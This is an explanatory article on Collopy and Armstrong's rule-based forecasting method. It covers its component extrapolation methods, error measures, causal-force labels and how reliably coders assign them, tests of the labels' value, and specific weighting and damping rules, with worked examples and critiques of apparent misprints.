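# Rule-based forecasting and the labelling of time series by causal forces

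## What extrapolation leaves out and how rules add it

Rule-based forecasting is a method for predicting a time series, which is a quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as a company's yearly sales. The forecaster makes several simple projections from past data and combines them, using written if-then rules to determine how much weight each one gets. Fred Collopy and J. Scott Armstrong began work on the method at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1980s and published a full version, with 99 rules, in 1992. Papers often shorten the name to RBF, which in machine learning usually stands for the unrelated radial basis function.

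Rule-based forecasting is meant to fill a gap in extrapolation, which *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (Armstrong, 1984) defines as forecasting that relies solely on the history of the series. Managers usually know things that this history does not show. *Rule-Based Forecasting* (Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, 2001) points out that they may know of a strike or a stock shortage whose effects have yet to reach the figures. They may also know that a past flood is unlikely to recur, or that a new competitor is about to open.

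*Rule-Based Forecasting* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1992), the paper that introduced the 99 rules, uses General Motors' sales as an example. The data stopped in 1970, at an odd-looking value, and the task was to forecast the next six years. From the plot, before looking at the later years, Collopy and Armstrong judged that something unusual must have happened in 1970. They then learned that a strike had cost the company 20 percent of its annual sales. A forecaster who knows about a strike will not project the loss forward, because strikes end. But in the sales figures alone, a strike looks just like a lasting loss of customers, and any method that gives recent years the most weight will carry the loss into the future.

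Collopy and Armstrong adjusted the 1970 figure to account for the strike. They also flagged it as unusual, which triggered a rule that replaces a suspect last value with the average of that value and the forecast the rules would have made for it a year earlier. If the rules had forecast 100 and the actual figure was 80, for example, the new forecast would start from 90. The averaging had a larger effect than the adjustment. They also treated the company's growth as a percentage rather than a fixed dollar amount. The resulting forecast was closer to actual sales than those of other methods.

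A forecaster could probably have done this at the time, at least in part. During the strike, a business report from Chicago, now in the Minneapolis Fed's files (1970), described most General Motors customers as apparently waiting, which suggests that many sales were delayed rather than lost. But the strike did not explain the whole dip. Time's *1970*, a review of that year in business, describes the strike as making "a weak year even worse", and according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, car sales before the strike were already the lowest since the 1961 recession. A forecaster who attributed the whole dip to the strike would have forecast too high, which is a fair argument for a rule that adjusts only halfway. The example is still more an illustration than a test, because Collopy and Armstrong worked some twenty years after the event, when the company's recovery was common knowledge,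 and the averaging rule applied to only two of the 126 series they studied.

### Four simple forecasts

In these rules, the *level* of a series is its estimated current value, which may differ from the last recorded value if that value was a fluke. The *trend* is the estimated change per period. The *horizon* is how far ahead the forecast reaches. The *functional form* is the way the series grows. It is additive if the series changes by similar amounts each period and multiplicative if it changes by similar percentages. The choice of form matters more at longer horizons. A series that starts at 100 and gains 10 a year reaches 200 after ten years, while one that gains 10 percent a year reaches 259. For multiplicative series, the forecaster first takes logarithms, which turn steady percentage growth into a straight line.

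A straight line fitted to decades of compounding growth passes below the latest values, so Collopy and Armstrong's additive forecast for General Motors began with a drop that nothing in the company's history justified. They found that they forecast more accurately when they chose the functional form by judgment than when they used whichever form fitted the past better. However, when they coded series separately, they agreed on the form for only 75 percent of those they checked.

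The rules work on four simple component methods. An invented firm has sales of 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 142 and 146 over seven years. Growth was steady at first and has recently slowed.

The *random walk* forecast is that every future value will equal the last observed value, which is 146 here. It has a level but no trend.

The *fitted line* is an ordinary least-squares regression on time that weights all seven years equally. Here it rises by about 7.9 a year and reaches 150.6 in year 7. Its slope is the *basic trend*, the long-run direction of the series.

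*Holt's exponential smoothing* gives recent years more weight, and its slope is the *recent trend*. The forecast for the next year is the current level plus the current trend. Once the actual figure is known, the new level is the forecast plus a fraction of the error, and the new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in level and the old trend. Suppose that fraction and the weight on the latest change are both one half, the level in year 1 is 100, the trend is 10, and the forecasts are exact through year 5. For year 6 the forecast is 150 and the actual figure is 142, so the level becomes 146. The level has risen by 6 and the old trend was 10, so the new trend is 8. For year 7 the forecast is 154 and the actual figure is 146, so the level becomes 150 and the trend 6. In practice, a computer tries many pairs of values for the fraction and the weight and keeps the pair that fits the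 history best.

*Brown's exponential smoothing*, the fourth component, also measures the recent trend. In Collopy and Armstrong's system, rules mostly set its smoothing fractions, while a search for the best fit sets those in Holt's method.

| Method | Level in year 7 | Trend per year | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 146 | 0 | 146 | 146 | 146 |
| Fitted line | 150.6 | 7.9 | 158.6 | 166.5 | 174.4 |
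| Holt's smoothing | 150 | 6 | 156 | 162 | 168 |
| Simple average of the three | 148.9 | 4.6 | 153.5 | 158.2 | 162.8 |

By year 10 the forecasts are 28 apart, and the seven numbers are not enough to determine which is right. The fitted line is the better guide if the slowdown is temporary, but the random walk is better if the market is full. Knowledge of the firm can help a forecaster judge which is the case.

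Without such knowledge, the standard advice is *equal-weights combining*, the simple average in the table's last row. It works because some methods forecast too high where others forecast too low, so their errors partly cancel. Armstrong and colleagues report that in empirical studies the average almost always has a much smaller error than the typical component, and sometimes a smaller error than the best one. It therefore became the benchmark for rule-based forecasting. Collopy and Armstrong took the benchmark for their tests from an earlier forecasting competition. It combined several smoothing methods, including Holt's and Brown's, but no random walk or fitted line, so it differed from an average of their own four components.

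The rules also draw on a second cautious habit, *damping*. The forecaster shrinks the trend more in later years because there is less reason to trust it further ahead. With a damping factor of 5 percent, the trend keeps its full size one year ahead, 0.95 of it two years ahead, and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of it three years ahead. Holt's trend of 6 would fall to 5.7 in the second year and about 5.4 in the third.

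### Measuring the error

In an *ex ante test*, the forecaster sets aside the last years of the record, forecasts them from the earlier data only, and compares the forecasts with the actual figures. This is a harder test than fitting the past. If the invented firm's record had stopped at year 5, a fitted line would have matched it perfectly and given 150 and 160 for the next two years. The actual figures were 142 and 146, so the line missed by 8 and 14. The random walk, which gave 140 for both years, missed by 2 and 6. Collopy and Armstrong set aside six years of each series and forecast one to six years ahead from a single starting point.

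Summarising such errors across many series is hard. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a problem with the root mean square error, long the favourite measure of academics and practitioners. The measure depends on the units of each series, so series with large numbers dominate the result. One researcher used it to choose the best method in a comparison on 1,001 series, but the statistician Christopher Chatfield later showed that five of those series had dominated the ranking.

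Percentage errors don't depend on the units of the series. If the invented firm sells 152 in year 8, Holt's forecast of 156 is off by 4, which is an absolute percentage error of 4/152, or 2.6 percent. The *median absolute percentage error*, or MdAPE, is the middle value of such errors across a set of forecasts. If five series give errors of 2.6, 4, 5, 9 and 60 percent, the MdAPE is 5 percent, while the 60 percent error raises the mean to 16 percent.

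Some series are also harder to forecast than others, and a 5 percent error is unimpressive on a series that hardly moves. The *relative absolute error* allows for this by dividing a method's error by that of the random walk. In year 8 the random walk is off by 6 and Holt's method by 4, so Holt's scores 4/6, or 0.67. The fitted line is off by 6.6 and scores 1.1, so the firm would have done better to assume no change. The simple average is off by 1.5 and scores 0.25, because some of the forecasts in it were too high and others too low.

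A cumulative version adds up the errors over the whole horizon before dividing. If sales in years 9 and 10 are 156 and 163, Holt's errors of 4, 6 and 5 add up to 15 and the random walk's errors of 6, 10 and 17 add up to 33, so the score is 15/33, or 0.45.

Armstrong and Collopy acknowledge that the ratio has weaknesses. When the random walk is almost exactly right, the divisor is close to zero and the score becomes very large, so they limit scores to between 0.01 and 10. The ratio also treats halving an error from 40 to 20 the same as halving it from 10 to 5, though a business may value the two differently. For choosing among methods, they recommend the median relative absolute error when there are few series and the MdAPE when there are many. Hyndman, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, later proposed dividing instead by the average error of a no-change forecast over the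 historical data, which is much less likely to be near zero. Most studies of rule-based forecasting came earlier and use the older measures.

### Where the rules came from

The 1,001 series belonged to the M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues reported in *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* in 1982. Experts ran more than twenty methods on them, over horizons of six to eighteen periods. The competition included only extrapolation methods because no data on causal variables were available, as Armstrong and Lusk (1983) explain in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*. Some of the researchers who commented on the results called for a way to combine judgment with statistical methods. In a 1984 review of 25 years of research, Armstrong concluded that sophisticated techniques had added almost nothing to accuracy and that forecasters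 should use simple methods and combine them. Together, these two recommendations nearly describe rule-based forecasting, but they lack rules for when to trust the trend and by how much.

In May 1988 Collopy and Armstrong sent questionnaires to 100 people who had spoken at a forecasting conference the year before, and 49 replied. Collopy and Armstrong (1992) report in *Expert Opinions About Extrapolation and the Mystery of the Overlooked Discontinuities* that the experts chose "neither agree nor disagree" 38 percent of the time across twelve proposed guidelines. When asked whether simpler models do better when a series is very noisy, 44 percent had no opinion, 32 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed.

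They did agree on a few things. Of those with an opinion, 83 percent favoured combining forecasts, and 92 percent thought that abrupt changes in a series should affect the choice of method. The second answer surprised the authors, who searched the indexes of 28 forecasting books on Armstrong's shelves and found that almost all, including Armstrong's own, ignored the subject. But forecasters can believe that abrupt changes matter without knowing what to do about them.

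Collopy next tried to get rules from experts in person, both by interviewing them about the rules they used and by protocol analysis, in which an expert thinks aloud on tape while forecasting real series. *Toward computer-aided forecasting systems* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1989) describes a pilot with two experts and six monthly series. The interviews took 23 minutes on average and the protocol sessions took 55.

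In the interviews, the experts said little about irregularities beyond general remarks on cleaning the data, but they talked about them constantly when thinking aloud over plots. Only the thinking aloud produced weights for the forecasting methods. One expert was given a series with strong growth and some unsettling points near the end. He listed the arguments for and against continuing the trend, then put half the weight on a trend method and half on no change. The growth stopped, and when he saw the outcome he said he had not been nervous enough.

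The full study had five experts: Armstrong himself, Chatfield, Robert Fildes, Makridakis and Steven Schnaars. Its interviews again yielded sensible but vague advice, such as to rely on the random walk given "high uncertainties or substantial irregularities", without specifying how high the uncertainties must be or how far to rely on it. An expert forecasting a series on the screen has to name what he sees and act on it. This gives most of what an if-then rule needs, a condition and an action together. Collopy and Adya, in *Expert Systems for Forecasting*, recommend protocol analysis especially for experts who lack awareness of their own processes. In this study, even those who believed they had explained themselves fully in the interview said something new when they worked with the plots.

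The comparison is limited because the pilot had only two subjects and the thinking aloud lasted more than twice as long as the interviews, which may partly explain why it yielded more. Interviews also revealed some rules that did not come up in the protocols, because six series cannot contain every situation. Collopy and one of the experts kept meeting over several months to fill the gaps. Even when thinking aloud, neither expert in the pilot forecast better than the mechanical average of six methods, but Collopy and Armstrong were less interested in the experts' forecasts than in their rules, which a computer could apply consistently.

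The developers had to turn even good expert advice into numbers. When one expert said to cut an erratic trend by a "fair amount", they started at 25 percent a year and tried 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent on 18 series, moving towards whatever reduced the error. If a weight moved to a value they could not explain, they undid the change and reviewed their reasoning. They also tried searching for the best weights automatically. This improved the fit to the series at hand, but often produced rules that made no sense or did worse on new data.

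## Labelling the forces that act on a series

Of Collopy and Armstrong's 99 rules, 23 depend on a judgment about which way outside factors are pushing the series, which cannot be calculated from past data. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) uses the term *causal force* for the combined directional effect of everything that influences the trend. For the invented firm whose yearly sales growth slowed from 10 to 4, the factors might include a growing number of customers, a new advertising campaign and a cheaper rival. The forecaster decides which way the factors push on balance and picks one of six labels, without estimating how much each one contributes.

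A label contains much less information than an econometric model, which uses the factors themselves. To build such a model, the forecaster has to know which factors matter, collect data on them, estimate their effects and then forecast the factors too, which can be harder than forecasting sales. A firm with thousands of products can rarely do this for each one. In a 2001 handbook chapter with Monica Adya, Collopy and Armstrong report that an expert usually needs less than a minute to label a series, and that one label often fits a whole group of series.

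### The six labels

*Growth* means that the forces push the series up, whatever its recent trend. An example is unit sales of a product that a firm is promoting in a healthy market. The forecaster extrapolates a recent rise in sales but discounts a recent fall.

*Decay* is the reverse. The cost of making a computer may rise for a year or two, but the underlying forces push it down, so the forecaster gives little weight to a rise.

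*Opposing* forces push against the current trend, whether it is up or down. For example, managers cut a company's inventories when they grow too large and costly to hold, and order more when they shrink so far that customers have to wait.

*Regressing* forces pull the series towards a mean. A baseball player who bats unusually well in the first three games of a season will probably drift back towards his own long-run average, or towards the average for new players if he has no record. If a series is below its mean and rising, regressing forces push it further up, while opposing forces push it down.

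*Supporting* forces push the series further in the direction it is already going.

The label *unknown* applies when the forecaster knows too little about the factors, or knows them well but cannot tell which will have the strongest effect.

| Label | Direction if the trend has been up | Direction if the trend has been down | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Unit sales of a promoted product |
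| Decay | Down | Down | Unit production costs |
| Opposing | Down | Up | Inventories as a percentage of sales |
| Regressing | Towards the mean | Towards the mean | Percentage of births that are male |
| Supporting | Up | Down | Real estate prices, perhaps |
| Unknown | No direction | No direction | Exchange rates |

A forecaster who uses Holt's exponential smoothing or a similar method tacitly assumes supporting forces, because the method extends the recent trend, up or down, regardless of its cause. Strictly, the label is correct only if the trend itself influences people's behaviour. House prices may sometimes work this way, because buyers who see prices falling in a neighbourhood may think less of it and offer less. Armstrong and Collopy (2001), in *Identification of Asymmetric Prediction Intervals through Causal Forces*, add the Dutch tulip craze and internet stocks as examples, but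 write that in years of work with hundreds of series they had yet to come across a supporting one.

Their earlier figures are slightly less absolute. In the 1993 study, they labelled none of the 79 series they were sure about as supporting, but gave that label to two (8 percent) of the 25 they were unsure about. The scarcity of supporting labels also depends on the two authors' views about what drives each series, since they assigned the labels.

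Holt's method assumes supporting forces, which are rare, but it works as well as it does because most economic series have been rising and have growth forces behind them, so the wrong assumption still gives the right direction. Problems arise when the trend conflicts with the forces. Armstrong and Collopy illustrate this with French inventories, where Holt's method extended a recent rise and its error over the next six years was about 1.7 times that of the random walk. They picked this series to make the point, so it does not show how often the problem occurs, but they also tested on several data sets what happens when a forecaster drops such trends.

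### Choosing a label

The forecaster first decides exactly what to forecast and how far ahead. The label applies to the quantity being forecast rather than the product, since unit sales of computers have growth forces while the cost of making them has decay forces. The label also depends on the horizon. Nobody knows what will move the stock market tomorrow, but Collopy and Armstrong consider its long-term forces to be growth. Nearly all the tests of the labels use annual data, and the authors expected the labels to help less with monthly figures, where short-term disturbances can hide the long-term causes.

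The next step is to list the important factors before choosing a label. For computer sales, the authors list rising incomes, a growing population, better machines, more software and lower prices. All of these push sales up, so the label is growth. Most lists are less one-sided, and it is worth looking for factors that push the other way. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an experiment in which people predicted the answers to general-knowledge questions. Those who wrote down one reason why they might be wrong made errors 4 percent smaller than those who wrote no reasons, while writing a reason in favour of their answer made little difference. Labelling a series is a different task, so the experiment is only weak evidence for writing down opposing factors, but doing so takes almost no effort.

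The forecaster then judges the net direction from the list, not from the plot. If someone writes "growth" because the line rises, the label will always agree with the trend and add nothing to Holt's method. Armstrong observes that people tend to see patterns in past data and predict that they will continue, even without a reason for them. At a forecasting conference in 2012, attendees received two 50-year charts of global temperature and extended them by 25 years. About half drew zigzag lines, probably to resemble the noise in the history, although a straight line would almost certainly have been more accurate.

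A second person should label the series independently. If the two people disagree or either has doubts, the safe label is "unknown". In their appendix, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) similarly advise forecasters to specify forces only when they are "obvious". When strong factors push in both directions, forecasters can also split the series into parts that are each pushed in a single direction, as Collopy and Yokum (2005) did with accident and sales figures in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*.

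Labelling a series "unknown" makes its forecast more cautious. The label moves 5 percentage points of the trend weight from the fitted line to the random walk and adds 5 percentage points to the damping of the long-range trend. If the series is noisy, the rules also apply twice as much extra damping for noise as they would if the label agreed with the trend.

### When the forces change

A label can go out of date. For example, growth can turn into decay if a firm stops promoting a product or a clearly better rival appears. Experts therefore need to revise a label whenever they expect the forces to change, even if the change is not yet visible in the figures.

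Epidemics are the authors' main example. Early on, every new case is another carrier, so the forces are labelled "growth". Later, immunisation and other preventive measures push cases down. The label may need to change while cases are still rising. For example, if the yearly cases of a disease are 100, 200, 350, 450 and 500, the increases are 100, 150, 100 and 50, so the rise starts to slow in the fourth year.

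With a growth label in year 5, the forecaster would project the rise to continue. Adding 50 cases a year gives 650 in year 8, while a line fitted to all five years gives 845. With a decay label, the forecaster would discount the rise and stay closer to 500. Even 500 could be far too high if the epidemic is about to end. In the published rules, a decay label mainly weakens an upward trend and does not add a downward one, because the label doesn't specify how fast the series will fall.

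For records of ten epidemics in China, Armstrong and Collopy used a mechanical test, treating the trend as contrary to the forces whenever the yearly change was getting smaller, as it was at 74 percent of their starting points. This is practical, but it takes the label from the data, although they advised judging the forces separately. A health official who knew when vaccination began could have dated the change without the case numbers.

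Collopy and Armstrong also show how much a label can change a forecast when the historical data stay the same. They forecast the volume of mail sent by members of the US Congress, for which growth seemed the obvious label. Then they imagined that a rule change in 1976 had made members pay for their own mailings, changed the label to decay and ran the same rules again. The two rule-based forecasts were very different, although an ordinary extrapolation would have been identical in both cases because the data up to 1976 were the same.

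Congress did not make that change, so nobody can check the decay forecast against real figures. The example shows that the rules are sensitive to the label, which helps if the label is right and does harm if it is wrong. It therefore matters whether different people would choose the same label.

### How well coders agree

The main figure on agreement is 81 percent, the share of 36 annual M-competition series for which Collopy and Armstrong independently chose the same causal force. Conditions were poor, since some series were titled only "Company Data" and neither author was an expert on the subjects. But they had also developed the labels themselves, and they acknowledge that they "share a common experience" and had not shown that others could repeat their judgments.

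In the later handbook chapter, Collopy and Armstrong call the 81 percent agreement better than chance because there were five possible categories. It was better than chance, but chance agreement is much higher than one in five when one label is so common. Across the full sample of 126 series, 68 percent had growth forces. If two coders each labelled a random 68 percent of series "growth", they would agree on that label for 0.68 × 0.68, or 46 percent, of the series. Matches on the other labels would bring the total to about half. On that basis, 81 percent is a little over 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for error.

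As a second check, Armstrong and Collopy asked eight outsiders, five academics and three practitioners, to label 18 series using only the series' names and a description of the labels, with no data or dates. The group's most common answer matched Armstrong and Collopy's own label for 13 of the series, which the two call excellent, given six possible labels. However, they had labelled 11 of the series as growth, so a person who answered "growth" every time would have matched 11.

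The outsiders' answers are more useful as evidence that people can label a series without seeing its plot than as a reply to the worry about hindsight, though Armstrong and Collopy offer them as both. The worry arises because they labelled series whose outcomes were already decades old. They say they worked quickly and had no idea what had happened to, for example, aluminium production in England, so they are unlikely to have remembered particular outcomes. But they and the outsiders all knew that most economies grew over the twentieth century, which a forecaster working in the 1930s could not have known.

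### Switching the labels on and off

To measure what the labels contribute, Armstrong and Collopy ran the full set of rules twice on the same series, once with their labels and once with every label set to unknown. All other inputs stayed the same. This was again an ex ante test over six years.

The two authors started with 126 series and left out 22 whose forces they could not identify. They divided the other 104 by how clear the forces were. A label counted as clear if they agreed on it, one of them chose it again about three months later, and neither reported any doubt. This left 79 clear series and 25 unclear ones. They expected labels to help with the clear series, especially at long horizons, where causes have more time to take effect. They had no firm expectation for the unclear ones.

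| Series | Number | One-year MdAPE, labels off | One-year MdAPE, labels on | Six-year MdAPE, labels off | Six-year MdAPE, labels on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear forces | 79 | 2.88 | 2.85 | 14.34 | 12.28 |
| Unclear forces | 25 | 3.52 | 3.36 | 13.03 | 13.93 |
| All | 104 | 2.98 | 2.85 | 14.26 | 12.53 |

For the clear series, the labels cut the median error six years ahead by 14 percent but made almost no difference one year ahead. For the unclear series, the six-year error rose by 7 percent. That rise was not statistically significant, so it does not prove that doubtful labels do harm, but it gives no reason to use them. The advice to choose "unknown" when in doubt rests on these results. It would apply to 47 of the 126 series in this sample, whose forces were either unclear or impossible to identify.

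The labels accounted for about a quarter of the system's improvement in accuracy over the equal-weights average. On the same 104 series, the six-year MdAPE was 19.6 for the equal-weights average, 14.26 for the rules without labels, and 12.53 for the rules with labels.

The ratios of forecast errors to those of the random walk show the same pattern. Armstrong and Collopy averaged them with a geometric mean, which suits ratios better than an ordinary average. For clear series forecast six years ahead, the labels reduced this mean by 22 percent, from 0.419 to 0.328. For unclear series, it rose from 0.708 to 0.814.

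The figure for all 104 series is almost certainly misprinted in the copy on the Wharton School's website, which gives 0.109 with labels and 0.479 without. The averages for the two groups with labels are 0.328 and 0.814, and the overall average cannot be lower than both. The 15 percent reduction reported in the text implies about 0.41, and weighting the two groups' figures by size also gives 0.41, so the intended number is probably 0.409. The same copy also states that the recent trend was upward in 26 percent of the unclear series. There are 25 of these series, so the percentage must be a multiple of 4, and 76 is more likely.

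The test probably overstates the benefit of the labels somewhat. Collopy and Armstrong had tuned the 99 rules on 90 of the 126 series with the labels on. Turning the labels off removed an input that the other weights had been adjusted to work with, so a system designed without labels might have done better than 14.26. The clear and unclear series also differed in other ways. For example, 96 percent of the clear series had a statistically significant long-run trend, compared with 64 percent of the unclear ones. Part of the difference between the groups may come from how steady the series were rather than how well Collopy and Armstrong understood the forces.

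The labels may also do little to distinguish one series from another. Of the 79 clear series, 73 (92 percent) were labelled growth, three opposing, two regressing and one decay. Long-run trends were upward in 96 percent of the clear series, and recent trends were upward in the same percentage. In most cases, then, the label only confirmed what the fitted line and Holt's method already showed. Its practical effect was to remove the caution the rules apply when a series has unknown forces.

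So the median error may have fallen from 14.34 to 12.28 mostly because the forecasts relied more on rising trends, in a sample where most series kept rising. A third run with every series labelled growth would have tested this, but Armstrong and Collopy do not report one. Such a run would have changed the labels of only six clear series, and changing six errors can move the median of 79 by only a few places in the ranking. A forecaster with a similar collection of series could probably have achieved much the same median error by assuming growth throughout.

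Series where the label and the trend disagree provide better evidence that the labels are informative. Armstrong and Collopy collected 671 forecasts in which the trend from Holt's method contradicted the label. The actual figure fell on the side of the forecast the label indicated 81 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if the labels were worthless. The share rose from 69 percent for forecasts one year ahead to 89 percent for six years ahead.

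The decay series are the most informative, since a forecaster who assumed growth throughout would have got their direction wrong. Actual values fell below Holt's forecast in 68 percent of cases one year ahead and in every case six years ahead. But these 157 forecasts came from only five series, and many covered overlapping years, so they amount to far fewer than 157 independent tests.

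## Turning labels and other features into a forecast

The label is one of 18 features that a forecaster needs before applying Collopy and Armstrong's rules to a series. Most of the others are answers to yes-or-no questions. A computer can answer some of these from the data alone, such as whether the basic trend points up and whether it is statistically significant. The forecaster answers others by looking at the plot, such as whether the recent trend is unstable or the last value is unusual. The forecaster needs knowledge of the subject to determine the label, the functional form and a few other features.

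The forecaster then cleans the data, estimates a level and a trend for each of two models, damps the trend of one of them, and blends the two. The short-range model is for next year and the long-range model is for several years ahead. Collopy and Armstrong use two models because different factors matter over different time spans. A price cut or an advertising campaign may affect car sales next year, while design, service and reliability matter more over five or six years.

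Adya, Collopy and colleagues (2000), in *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge*, estimate that two experts needed about five minutes to code and reconcile ten features of one series, or more than 200 hours for a later competition with 3,003 series. They automated six of the ten. Their program detects a change in the basic trend, for instance, by comparing the slopes in different parts of the history. On 122 series, the program sometimes coded a feature differently from the experts, but the forecasts were about as accurate either way.

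### Cleaning the data

Under rule 1, the forecaster deletes early years that belong to a different process, such as the start-up period of a new product. Under rule 2, the forecaster takes logarithms if the series is multiplicative. The trend is then a growth rate, which the later rules act on. For example, if sales grow by 10 percent a year, damping the trend by 5 percent leaves growth of about 9.5 percent.

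Under Rule 3, the forecaster corrects the figure for any year affected by a known event, such as a strike or a natural disaster. Rule 4, the averaging rule that helped with General Motors, applies if the last observation still looks unusual after any such correction. The last observation has its own rule because it strongly affects both the level and the recent trend, so an error there distorts the forecast more than an error ten years earlier.

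Rule 5 covers other outliers, meaning isolated values more than two standard deviations from the fitted line. The forecaster moves each one to exactly two standard deviations from the line. If the fitted value for a year is 100, the standard deviation is 5 and the recorded value is 125, the forecaster changes 125 to 110.

### Estimating the level

For the short-range level, Collopy and Armstrong start with 20 percent of the weight on the random walk, none on the fitted line, and 40 percent each on Holt's and Brown's smoothing. The line gets no weight because it tends to lag behind the latest values. The random walk gets only 20 percent because it relies on the last observation, which may contain measurement error. If the series has jumped to a new level before, they move 10 percentage points from the smoothing methods to the random walk, since the latest value may be the first sign of another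 jump. The long-range level starts from the same weights, but if the basic trend is steady, they move 5 percentage points from the random walk to the line, which draws on more data.

Adya and Lusk (2013), in *Rule Based Forecasting [RBF]*, work through the jump rule in a simplified version without Brown's method. The level is 24,980 by the random walk, 32,874 by the fitted line and 28,002 by Holt's method. Their starting weights of 40, 20 and 40 percent would give 27,768. Because the series has jumped before, they move 10 percentage points of weight from Holt's method to the random walk and get 27,465, which is about 1 percent lower. Most single rules change a forecast by roughly this much, and a forecast changes a great deal only when several rules apply at once.

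The label affects the level slightly. Suppose the rules would have forecast 100 for the last year and the actual figure was 110. With growth forces, the forecaster adds 15 percent of the miss, or 1.5, because the miss was in the expected direction. The forecaster adds 1 with decay forces and 1.25 with unknown forces.

Two other level rules cannot be right as printed. Rule 34 applies when the last observation differs from the estimated level in the direction of the causal forces, and it is meant to move the level towards that observation. Its formula divides the absolute gap between the two by the standard deviation of the series around its trend, then adds 0.3 times the result to the level. Because the formula always adds, it raises the level under decay forces when it should lower it. Rule 35, for the opposite case, has the same flaw in reverse. The adjustment is also far too large for series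 in logarithms. A gap of one standard deviation would add 0.3 to the natural log of the level, raising the forecast by 35 percent. Collopy and Armstrong treated 83 percent of their series as multiplicative, so their program almost certainly didn't use the formulas as printed.

### Weighting the trends

For the short-range trend, the forecaster starts from the weights in the first row below, then adds or subtracts percentage points for each condition that holds.

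| Rule | Condition | Random walk | Fitted line | Holt's | Brown's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Starting weights | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | Forces unknown | +5 | −5 | | |
| 41 | Basic and recent trends disagree, or both contradict the forces | +15 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 42 | Basic and recent trends disagree, and the basic trend is steady | | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| 43 | Forces contradict the basic trend | | −30 | +15 | +15 |
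| 44 | At least six moves in a row in the same direction | | −10 | +5 | +5 |
| 45 | Recent trend unstable | +20 | | −10 | −10 |
| 46 | Suspicious recent pattern | +10 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| 47 | Basic trend not statistically significant | +5 | −5 | | |
| 48 | Last observation unusual | | +10 | −5 | −5 |

Collopy and Armstrong do not specify how to divide the points when a rule takes them from several methods. The table divides them equally, as Adya and Lusk do in their version of rule 41.

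The random walk has no trend, so giving it weight shrinks the combined trend. If its weight is 15 percent, the combined trend is 15 percent smaller than the weighted average of the other methods' trends. Rules 40, 41, 45, 46 and 47 shrink the trend this way when the forecaster cannot name the causal forces, when the evidence conflicts, when the recent trend or pattern has changed markedly, or when the long-run slope could be due to chance. In each case, Collopy and Armstrong argue that a doubtful trend calls for a more cautious projection.

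The remaining rules shift weight between the long-run trend and the recent one. The smoothing methods, which estimate the recent trend, start with 80 percent of the weight because recent data are the better guide to next year. When the two trends disagree, rule 42 makes the split more even. When the causal forces contradict the long-run trend, rule 43 favours the recent one. Many consecutive moves in one direction suggest that the recent trend is stable, so rule 44 also favours it. An unusual last value distorts the recent trend more than the long-run one, so rule 48 moves weight back to the long-run trend.

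It makes sense to apply rule 43 only when the causal forces are known, because the reason given for the rule concerns forces that oppose the trend. Taken literally, the rule would also cover a series with unknown forces, since forces without a direction are "not in the same direction" as any trend.

The same ten rules apply to the long-range trend as rules 75 to 84, along with a few more. If the basic trend is steady, rule 85 moves 15 points from the smoothing methods to the fitted line, because the long-run trend is a better guide further ahead. If the basic and recent trends disagree, rule 86 takes 10 points from the line and spreads them over the other methods. If the basic trend has been changing, a line through the whole history may describe a process that no longer exists, so rule 87 takes 25 points from the line and gives 20 to the random walk and 5 to Brown's method.

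Rule 87 takes 25 points from the line's weight, which starts at only 20. Collopy and Armstrong require the weights to stay positive and add up to 100 percent, so the subtraction would have to stop early. The long-range starting weights are probably misprinted. The 1992 paper gives them only by stating that rules 75 to 84 are the same as rules 39 to 48, but the reason given for rule 39 is that smoothing suits short-range forecasts. Adya and Lusk, who worked from a corrected version of the rules, start the long-range trend with 60 percent on the line and 40 percent on Holt's method.

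Their version does not settle the matter, because it also differs from the 1992 list in other numbers. For the long-range trend, they move 10 points instead of 5 when the forces are unknown, and take 30 points from the line instead of 25 when the basic trend is changing. They also give the line a short-range starting weight of 20 percent in a table but 40 percent in an example.

Regressing forces have a separate rule, number 88, because the forecaster can use the mean as a target. Suppose a series is at 80, its mean is 100, and it is two years into a return to the mean that usually takes ten. It must rise by 2.5 a year to cover the remaining 20 in eight years. The forecaster then takes a weighted average, with 80 percent on that figure and 20 percent on the trend from the other rules. If that trend is 1 a year, the result is 2.2 a year.

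Rule 88 also has a condition that should keep the return slow. As printed, it requires the series to have already spent more than half the usual time returning. This leaves fewer years to cover the remaining distance and makes the return faster, so the inequality sign is probably reversed.

A third of the 99 rules set the smoothing fractions in Brown's method, once for each model. The fraction for the short-range level starts at 0.7, and the forecaster multiplies it by R-squared, the share of the variation in the series that the fitted line explains. The noisier the series, the lower the fraction, and the more years the estimate draws on. The printed rules call R-squared "variation about the trend", which is confusing because a high value means little variation. Rule 23 is for smooth series, but its condition, a coefficient of variation above 0.9, would select extremely rough ones. Rule 15,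 its counterpart for the level, uses R-squared instead.

Adya and colleagues later dropped Brown's method and reduced the 99 rules to 64. On 36 series, the median error rose from 2.5 to 2.8 percent one year ahead and from 12.9 to 13.9 percent six years ahead. These increases are small considering that a third of the rules were removed, and the smaller system is much easier to check by hand.

### Damping the long-range trend

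The forecaster next works out a damping factor, D, for the long-range model. It starts at zero and grows with each reason for doubt:

- Rule 89 adds 5 percent if the forces are unknown.
- Rule 90 adds 5 percent if the basic and recent trends disagree.
- Rule 91 adds 5 percent for each of the two trends that contradicts the forces.
- Rule 92 adds (1 − R²)/B for noise, and twice that if the forces are unknown or the long-range trend runs against them.
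- Rules 93 and 94 add 5 percent for a suspicious pattern and 10 percent for an unstable recent trend.

B is the *blend period*, the number of years over which the forecast moves from the short-range model to the long-range one. Rule 96 sets it at six years for annual data, on the assumption that this is long enough for the causal forces to affect most series significantly.

The original 5 percent for unknown forces was mild. When Adya and colleagues had to forecast without any labels, they raised it to 40 percent for annual data.

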